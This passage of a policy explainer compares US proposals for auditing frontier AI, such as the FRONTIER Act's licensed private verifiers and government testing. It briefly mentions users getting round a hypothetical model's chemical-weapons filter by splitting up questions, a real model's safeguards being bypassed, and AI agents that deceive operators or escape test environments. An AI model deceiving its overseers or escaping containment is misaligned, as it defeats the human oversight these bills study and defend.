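Recruitment is another reason to prefer private firms. King expects former employees of major AI companies, insurance industry veterans and experts from government AI safety institutes to found or join verifiers. Many of these people could earn far more at a developer than a federal agency is allowed to pay, and a private verifier could come closer to matching those salaries.

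The United States already uses licensed private testers for other products. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognizes competing private laboratories, such as UL, to certify electrical equipment for use in workplaces. Those laboratories follow detailed published standards that specify, for example, how hot a component may get. An AI verifier would have to invent many of its own tests, so the precedent supports licensing private verifiers more than it supports the claim that competition among them will produce good methods.

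King thinks competition will reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may also want to avoid one known for being strict. The bill therefore relies on licensing as well as competition, and requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry.

Verifiers may also have too few customers for much competition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that only about five companies would need an IVO. If each company kept the same verifier for years to avoid explaining its systems to a new one, the market might support only two or three verifiers. Fathom acknowledged in June that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally than mandatory verification. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year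 on the number of verifiers, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others from entering the market.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts frontier developers by their revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years, counting any affiliated companies. Halyard, Tamarack and Petrel are imaginary developers that have each trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Halyard, which developed H-4, is a large company with a popular product. Tamarack is smaller and growing quickly. Petrel is a research company with a lot of money from investors and almost no products to sell.

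| | Petrel | Tamarack | Halyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | $20 million | $900 million | $18 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $12 billion | $4 billion | $25 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
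| Annual registration with Commerce | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular risk summaries on models used internally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO | No | No | Yes |

Petrel has spent more than the $10 billion threshold for a very large developer, but it has the lightest duties of the three companies. A company has to exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier, and Petrel's revenue is below even the $50 million threshold for a large developer. King calls this a loophole and would count a company as very large if it crossed either threshold, which would put Petrel in the same tier as Halyard and leave Tamarack where it is.

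Petrel would still have to publish a report before or when it released a new model. The report would include the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and any assessments of catastrophic risk made under Petrel's framework. But Petrel wouldn't be required to have a framework, so it might have no such assessments to report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which advocates outside audits, supports requiring them for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press. Such a requirement would cover Petrel regardless of its revenue.

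The sponsors defend the tiers as a way to spare smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's five original cosponsors, praised its focus on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Focusing on the richest companies makes sense if they have the most dangerous models, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because it depends on how many customers a model has as well as on what it can do.

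### The framework and the annual audit

Tamarack would have to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has a dangerous capability, how it tests for one, and how the results affect its decisions to release the model or use it internally. It would also have to describe how it uses outsiders to check its risk assessments, protects model weights, and responds to critical safety incidents.

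Tamarack's framework would have to meet minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These might be strict enough to rule out a framework with very few tests, or might only repeat the list of topics in the bill. An auditor has to take the framework as given, so the rigor of Tamarack's audit would depend on those requirements and on how ambitious Tamarack chose to be.

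The company could also change its framework without permission, although it would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days. A developer that found a safety threshold inconvenient could therefore raise it, release a model and explain the change afterward.

The auditor would not need a federal license, but the bill requires demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and bars any financial interest between auditor and developer. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, describe significant departures from it, and judge whether the senior staff responsible had enough power to carry it out. Tamarack would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

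Auditors would be entitled to see the records and systems they needed and to question staff, but the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. These restrictions would help protect secrets from rivals and foreign governments, but would also make it harder for an auditor to consult a colleague elsewhere or return to a document months later.

### How an IVO would assess a developer

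Halyard would need an annual audit like Tamarack's and would also have to hire a licensed IVO of its choice. The IVO would assess the framework, along with Halyard's governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds. The assessment would also cover models that only Halyard's staff use, which Hassabis's pre-release tests could miss.

The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted materials and to the company's people and systems. Halyard could impose confidentiality and security rules, but the bill requires them to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If Halyard withheld something important, the IVO would have to describe the limitation in its report.

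Suppose the IVO reports on March 1 that users can get around H-4's chemical weapons filter by splitting up their questions. It recommends a monitor that examines whole conversations. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the following steps would then apply:

1. The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as Halyard, so Halyard can't have it softened first.
2. By March 15 Halyard tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendation.
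3. Within seven days of Halyard's reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. By March 31 Halyard sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

The IVO would choose how often to repeat the assessment, with a minimum of once every six months. If it discovered that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, perhaps because an update had made H-4 more capable, it would have seven days to send a new report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

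The bill is less clear about what happens if Halyard refuses to add the monitor. It assumes that the company will act on recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to. Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day if they fail to retain an IVO, deny it access, ignore its report or mislead the Under Secretary, but the bill doesn't list a poor assessment as a violation. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order if catastrophe were imminent. If a weakness were serious but not an imminent danger, Halyard might face little more than bad publicity, although someone later injured by H-4 could use the published report in a lawsuit.

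Fathom supports the bill but wants to close this gap. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, Fathom (2026) called for a fuller range of government tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The maximum fine of $1 million a day would also affect the companies very differently. It is more than Tamarack's average daily revenue but only about a sixteenth of Halyard's. Halyard could deny an IVO access to its records for three months and pay $90 million for that violation, about half a percent of its three-year revenue. A court could order Halyard to open the records in the meantime, and an injunction might worry the company more than the fine.

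The US attorney general could bring these cases, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. Trahan's office defended shared enforcement in the June draft, arguing that the federal government should not be a single point of failure. A state could sue if an administration friendly to AI companies declined to.

### The standard

The IVO would judge whether Halyard achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the bill's term for safeguards that leave a model's anticipated benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. In symbols, the safeguards are acceptable if

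*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit of the model, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place and *L* is the loss it would cause. This is only one reading of the bill, and a verifier could give extra weight to losses that society could not recover from.

The test compares the model's total benefit with its remaining risk. It doesn't directly measure whether the developer could make the model safer at low cost. In the earlier example, H-4's expected loss is $50 million a year. Suppose the model produces $2 billion of benefits a year, and a new safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve the risk. The safeguard is worth buying, because it would prevent $25 million of expected loss a year, five times its cost. But H-4 satisfies the definition without it, since $2 billion is much more than $50 million.

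American negligence law often approaches the same problem differently. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the harm expected without it. Halyard would probably be negligent under that test. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for assessments to make verifiers look for cheap improvements, which would bring the bill closer to Hand's approach.

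The bill's definition would also let a developer take more risk with a more popular product. If H-4's benefits doubled because twice as many people used it, Halyard could in principle accept twice the expected loss. The people who bear that risk may not be the ones who benefit, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Fathom describes adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as "one public standard" for developers and verifiers. Two verifiers could still disagree about whether the same model meets it, because they would have to estimate both the benefits and the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more precise goal. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Congress could choose a similar figure for AI, but a verifier would still need a credible way to measure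 whether a model met it.

### Licensing and revocation

To apply for a license, an organization would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests, how it would keep them current and prescribe corrections, and the qualifications of its staff. It could hire specialists, such as a laboratory with expertise in toxins, for part of the work, but would remain responsible for what they did. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary.

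To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assessed. If testing is too immature to ensure this, a cautious Under Secretary might have to reject every applicant, while one who wanted to get the system running might have to overstate what the tests can do.

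Developers would benefit if the Under Secretary refused to license anyone. Very large developers would have a year to retain an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so without a license the year would never begin. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of December. If the Under Secretary then took another six months to license the first verifier, Halyard could wait until July 2029 to retain one, and the first assessment might not arrive until the end of that year. The compliance audits would start sooner, by July 2028.

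The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license on several grounds, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified failed the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they find, which may partly offset the temptation to please a client.

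Revocation is a strong threat if the government can tell which verifiers are bad, but that is difficult because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless verifier approves a client whose models have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year. There is a 90% chance that no disaster will happen in the first five years, in which case the verifier's record will look perfect. Even with five such clients, the chance of five years without a disaster is about 60%, if the risks are independent.

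The Under Secretary would therefore need other ways to find careless verifiers, such as ordering an extra assessment that repeats a verifier's work and comparing the results. If a second verifier found a dangerous weakness that the first missed, the first could lose its license before anyone was hurt. The bill permits such checks but doesn't require a regular program of them.

The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it assessed, except when its willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations would not be liable. Without immunity, a verifier might face billions of dollars in claims from a single disaster, and few organizations would enter the business. But the immunity would also cover ordinary negligence, which removes a reason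 to be careful, so keeping verifiers honest would depend mostly on the license.

The license would be easier to trust if the bill included more detail about the office that grants it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in a definition, under which the Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes nine sections, none of which gives the office staff or a general budget. Developers' fees would cover the cost of the registry, but the office would also have to write three sets of regulations and judge applicants' technical plans. The Senate would not vote on the Under Secretary, so it would have no confirmation hearing at which to question the person who decides who may verify Halyard.

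### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, covered schools, workers and cybersecurity as well as frontier safety. Its audit scheme was simpler than the FRONTIER Act's. An IVO would conduct a single "audit and assessment" every six months to check whether a developer was complying with its duties and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), explains that the director of CAISI would license and oversee the IVOs.

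| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | CAISI's director | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Lowest tier | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Any developer past the computing threshold |
| Highest tier | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
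| Outside review | Combined IVO audit and assessment every six months | Annual compliance audit for large and very large developers; IVO assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
| Funding | $100 million a year for CAISI | Fees to run the registry |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No equivalent section |

The FRONTIER Act's new thresholds weaken the bill in one way, but they help by bringing Petrel into the lowest tier. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), Petrel would not have counted as a frontier developer because it earned too little. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist whose new company raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

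The FRONTIER Act requires less of Tamarack than the June draft did. If Tamarack earned $550 million of its $900 million last year, the draft would have classed it as a large developer and required an IVO to judge its safeguards. The Act requires only a compliance audit, so no licensed verifier would have to judge whether Tamarack's promises are strong enough. The change saves Tamarack money and lets the few qualified verifiers concentrate on the biggest companies, but it also means a company can develop a very capable model for several years before an IVO has to examine its safety measures.

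The sponsors also took licensing away from CAISI. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the June draft would have moved the center out of NIST and made it something close to a regulator. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can develop shared tests, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. This separation may also make companies more willing to show the center unreleased models, since it couldn't penalize them. But the Under Secretary's office would have to build its expertise from nothing or borrow CAISI's.

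Many of the draft's critics preferred the new version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had considered the June text harmful on balance, but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports. The critics preferred it partly because its restriction on state laws was narrower.

Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption of state laws and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, so an employee could report a theft of model weights that way. But an employee who knew that Halyard was hiding test results from its IVO would have no comparable way to report it, and the bill would not protect them from being fired for speaking up. Such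 reports matter because even a verifier with broad access has to know which records to ask for.

### The developers' own versions

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The company proposed giving policymakers continuing access to information about progress toward self-improving AI, powerful models used internally, security, and whether safeguards work.

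OpenAI's plan also included outside auditors, but gave the government less control over them than either congressional text. According to Fathom's comparison, each developer would hire its own auditor rather than choose one from a government-licensed group. CAISI would set only the audit methods, whereas the June draft would have had it set the safety outcome too. The government's role would be advisory. If Halyard's auditor tested H-4 by an approved method and found that it solved 62 of the 200 nerve agent problems, no public standard would determine whether 62 was too many. Fathom has campaigned for licensed verifiers and is not neutral, but its comparison is specific enough to be useful.

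In September, OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's audit provision without endorsing the whole bill. For a company of its size, an annual check that it follows its own framework would add little to what it accepted later that month in the White House accord, while an IVO with the power to call that framework inadequate would add much more.

Anthropic's June framework went further than OpenAI's. It said that "self-assessment is not enough" and called for qualified independent evaluators, with standards, licensing and pooled funding to help them develop. It also proposed safeguards to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. CAISI would set the safety outcomes, and the government could block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are narrower and apply only to imminent catastrophic risks.

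A draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Registration usually requires less than licensing, because a licensing official has to judge whether applicants are competent, while a register may only record their names and contact details. Commerce could narrow the difference by setting strict conditions for registration and removing evaluators that break them.

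Fathom presented these proposals as part of a broad convergence on independent verification, and included Google DeepMind because its policy chief, Owen Larter, had called for a flexible approach based on standards. Six weeks later, Hassabis proposed combining the jobs that Fathom wants to separate, which showed that Fathom's description had left out a lot of disagreement. The companies and the sponsors agree that outsiders should examine frontier models, but disagree about who chooses the outsiders and what happens when a model does badly.

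### State versions

State legislators proposed a voluntary version of the idea before it reached Congress. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would gain a defense against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The organizations would submit plans for keeping risks acceptable and could lose their designation if their methods became obsolete. The FRONTIER Act contains similar provisions.

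The two bills protect different parties from lawsuits. The original SB 813 would protect developers that join, which gives them a reason to volunteer but could leave an injured person without compensation if the certificate was wrong. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for very large developers, so they need no incentive to join, and it gives immunity to the verifier instead.

The 2025 version of California's AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public registry in which AI auditors enroll before performing certain audits, and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The registry would help companies check whether an auditor has a history of complaints. It would be less useful for judging whether the auditor can find a dangerous weakness in a frontier model, which is the main question in federal licensing.

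Other states have moved cautiously. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a formal study of the IVO model in April 2026, and that Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May. Connecticut will set safety outcomes, independent experts will check whether products meet them, and companies that pass can advertise that they did. Fathom favors voluntary participation for ordinary harms to people and property, but thinks participation should be mandatory where the risk is catastrophic. The pilot could show whether verifiers can attract customers and agree on what counts as a pass. It will be a weaker test of whether they can stand up to a company like Halyard, because a company that dislikes strict verification can stay out.

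### H.R. 9925 in committee

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has made little progress since the House referred it to two committees in July. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add provisions on keeping models inside their test environments (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

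By mid-September the bill was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to get one in November and to combine the bill with other parts of the June draft for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow." Eleven bills carrying most of that draft had cleared the Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor.

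Trahan summarized a revised bill on November 19, which made the old text a weaker basis for a vote. A week later she had still not published the new text, Broadband Breakfast reported. That left little time for a hearing, a markup and votes in both chambers before the Congress ends on January 3. Lieu, who becomes Democratic caucus chair in January, is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act may therefore have to compete with a leader of the new majority or persuade him to adopt their system of licensed verifiers.

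## The case for testing by the government itself

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private verifiers to examine AI models, and developers would choose which verifier to hire. Some lawmakers and campaigners think this leaves too much to private companies. They want a public body to set the safety standard, and many also want public employees to do at least part of the testing.

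Developers have a lot to gain from a favorable result, while a federal examiner has no share in a model's sales. If Halyard spent a billion dollars training H-4, a finding that H-4 is too dangerous to release could cost the company most of that money. This can affect the work of even honest testers at Halyard. They decide how long to spend attacking the filter, whether to blame a bad result on a faulty test, and whether 40 solved problems or 80 should trigger extra safeguards, and they may lean toward release each time.

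Outside testers who rely on a company's goodwill have a milder version of the same problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). CAISI faces the same pressure because its agreements are voluntary. A tester with a legal right of access could write a harsh report and still see the next model. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers that right too, so this is a stronger argument against voluntary testing than against private testing.

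The secrecy argument applies to all private testers. Suppose H-4 describes how to shape a component of a nuclear weapon. A weapons scientist at Los Alamos might know within minutes whether the description is correct, but a tester without a security clearance can't tell, because the correct answer is classified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, so a private firm that collected H-4's best answers might be creating classified documents. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government already evaluate risks to nuclear secrets.

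Clearances matter less for other dangers. In an interview for Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee said that testing AI for weapons risks might need national security expertise, but that a private tester might know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

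Supporters also think that only public officials should decide how much risk the public has to accept. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that H-4 helps somebody make a nerve agent, but that expertise doesn't qualify the engineer to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is low enough. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that judgment to a private verifier.

### The coalition letter to the Senate

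On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter listing minimum demands, which ARI (2026) published. The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's frontier AI law, signed as an individual.

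They mainly demanded that the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory, independent evaluations before a developer deploys a model to customers or its own staff, and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules. They pointed to the summer's incidents with AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that if transparency is voluntary, companies will disclose only what they choose to.

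The signatories asked for independent evaluation, which a sufficiently independent licensed private verifier could provide. They did not ask for federal employees to do the testing. The FRONTIER Act would partly satisfy them in Halyard's case but not in Petrel's, because Petrel would have no outside examiner. The coalition's minimum is therefore public standards, and ARI's own framework goes further by adding public examiners.

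Some campaigners want to go further than testing. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would also suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Associated Press reports that a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development.

### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

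Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025, ten months before the FRONTIER Act. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to establish a testing program. The department is a natural choice because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, employ thousands of scientists with security clearances and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

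The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would require every developer of a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part, whatever its revenue, so Petrel would have the same duties as Halyard. On request, Halyard would have to hand over H-4's code, training data, weights and design details. If it refused, it could not sell access to H-4 or publish the weights. It would also face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act's $1 million is a maximum.

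The department's testers would try to defeat H-4's safeguards, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers, and then send Halyard a formal report on the risks. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests before release. If the testers found that H-4 could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, Halyard could still release it, because it would have cooperated fully with the testing. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't clearly require developers to wait for the results.

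Hawley and Blumenthal designed their bill partly to gather evidence before Congress writes rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements, and update it at least once a year. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

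The bill's definitions suit a research program better than a licensing system. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, which could include a chatbot writing four paragraphs when asked for three. A definition this broad does little harm if officials are only collecting data, but Congress would need a narrower one before it used test results to keep models off the market.

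*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction, welcomes the bill but notes that developers would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it internally. The bill narrows this gap slightly by counting a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the Secretary could arguably ask for information from then on. But officials would first have to learn that the model existed.

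LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. Jacobs and Maloy revived part of the idea in July 2026 with the narrower ATOMIC Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) says the national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks, including whether a model generates sensitive nuclear information or gets around its guardrails. The case for government testers is strongest for nuclear risks, and few private firms would compete for the work.

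### Government examiners, with private help later

In August 2026, ARI published a broader design, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would apply to any company that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue threshold either. A regulator would set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework in five areas: chemical, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control.

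The standards could change as testing improved, but could never reduce the margin of safety. If the regulator had required Halyard to add its chemical weapons filter once a model solved 40 problems, Halyard could not respond to H-4's score of 62 by raising the threshold to 80. The FRONTIER Act might allow that change.

One team of federal employees would test the models, and another would examine how the company works, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch things the other would miss. For example, a test might show that H-4 had crossed a danger threshold while Halyard did nothing, and an examination of Halyard's records might show that it had skipped some of its own tests.

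The Federal Reserve is a model for government oversight, but its supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Even examiners with excellent access may be slow to use their powers against a company that looks successful.

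ARI would eventually let private verifiers share the work, but only in areas where the government certified that enough competent firms existed. The arrangement would change in three phases:

| | Does the developer follow its framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | Government examiners | Government examiners |
| Phase two | Government examiners and a verifier chosen by the developer | Government examiners |
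| Phase three | Two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, with the government still conducting a share of examinations | Government examiners |

The right-hand column is the same in every row. This is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, under which private IVOs would judge whether safeguards are adequate. ARI would delegate only compliance checking, which it considers a technical matter.

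ARI expects the government to need private firms because of the volume of examinations, not because it lacks the skill to do them. If five developers each needed an examination in all five areas, one round would take 25 examinations, and every major new model would add more. From the start, the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits. ARI's approach might protect them from some claims while government examiners were checking the same things, but would reduce that protection as the government came to depend on the verifiers.

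The framework doesn't require a private market to develop, but the regulator must be able to examine every covered developer from the first day. ARI doesn't estimate how many examiners that would take.

### CAISI or IVOs as the vetting body

In his memo for Third Way, a center-left think tank, Sexton wants somebody to judge whether a frontier model is safe before it is released to the public. A model that failed would stay off the market. S. 2938 does not include this decision.

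Sexton thinks the government already makes such decisions, but badly. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted administration officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, in his view, but the government did not restrict it. Officials later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed.

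Sexton compares CAISI and the licensed IVOs, either of which could make these decisions more predictably, but doesn't choose between them. CAISI would be simpler. It belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and could use classified information more easily than a private company. But government reviews can be slow, and a president could misuse the power over releases if it sat directly under the White House.

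IVOs might be faster and would put some distance between the White House and the evaluators. However, developers would pay them and might come to treat them as rubber stamps. Sexton also points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft requires anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether to block a model. An IVO that found an imminent danger would report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order, so the final decision would still carry the political risk of the CAISI option.

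Whichever body decided whether to block a model, Sexton would have evaluators work throughout development and after release, and would make any block temporary and reversible where possible. He would give companies that defend critical infrastructure access to new models first. He would fund CAISI either way, because the IVOs would need common standards and an agency that understood their work.

### The SAFE AI outline and the Senate

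The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined on November 19, would combine several of these elements. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, it would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their work. The government could impose civil penalties and, in an emergency, stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process for companies and describe the bill as a minimum that states could exceed.

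Maloy added that the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The sponsors didn't say in their announcement who would do the checking. The bill would look like the first phase of ARI's plan if federal employees did it, but would be closer to the FRONTIER Act with stronger government powers if private firms did. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text from experts and committees, so they may not have decided yet.

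The Senate may have as much influence over the answer. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it again in January. Roll Call reports that under her October framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and both the government and private groups would then test the models continuously. She had earlier cosponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, but with voluntary standards, so her position has changed considerably within a year.

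Other Democrats disagree about how far to go. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado prioritizes "robust third-party evaluation requirements", in the words of WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and prove in isolated government facilities that high-risk systems are safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan would also require companies to bargain with unions and would separate AI developers from cloud providers. These provisions would make it much harder to win Republican votes for the testing.

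### Budget and staff

The most practical objection is that the government isn't equipped to do the testing. If each CAISI employee costs $300,000 a year in pay and overhead, the center's $15 million budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing. With the $100 million a year in the June draft, it could employ 200 people and have $40 million left. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, and notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has asked for the same amount.

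Support for the funding is therefore unusually broad, but the bills don't guarantee the money. An authorization only allows Congress to spend, and a separate appropriations law has to provide the funds. The FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's $100 million, and S. 2938 authorizes no money. The 90-day deadline in S. 2938 is also optimistic, because federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a high-level clearance may add months.

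Supporters can reply that the sums are small compared with what developers spend. Halyard spends more than $8 billion a year on AI, and $100 million is a little over 1% of that. Fees of $20 million each from five developers would cover it, and Jayapal would fund her testing authority through charter fees. Low federal salaries are a harder problem, but ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories, so most of their scientists are not on the federal pay scale. The British government gave its AI testing body an initial £100 million in 2023 and has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that a public tester can attract good people if it has money and interesting work.

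An agency that has authority but lacks expertise may end up relying on the companies it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the agency's staff had not fully understood the flight control software involved in both. ARI's rule that the government must always conduct a share of examinations itself would help prevent this. Some of the necessary test methods do not exist yet, as Khan pointed out about OpenAI's June proposal, so money alone would not solve every problem.

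### Delay

Government reviews have a reputation for taking years. Sexton mentions a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. A similar wait would effectively ban an AI model, because the model would be obsolete before the review ended.

The FDA's history also shows how to make reviews faster. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. By the end of the decade, the typical review of a new drug had fallen from around two years to around one. Critics worry that the fees have made the agency too eager to please companies, so speeding up reviews this way may make a regulator somewhat less independent.

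Examiners could also start earlier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies to review safeguards while engineers are still building a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. An examiner who had followed H-4 through training would need less time at the end than one who first saw it a month before release.

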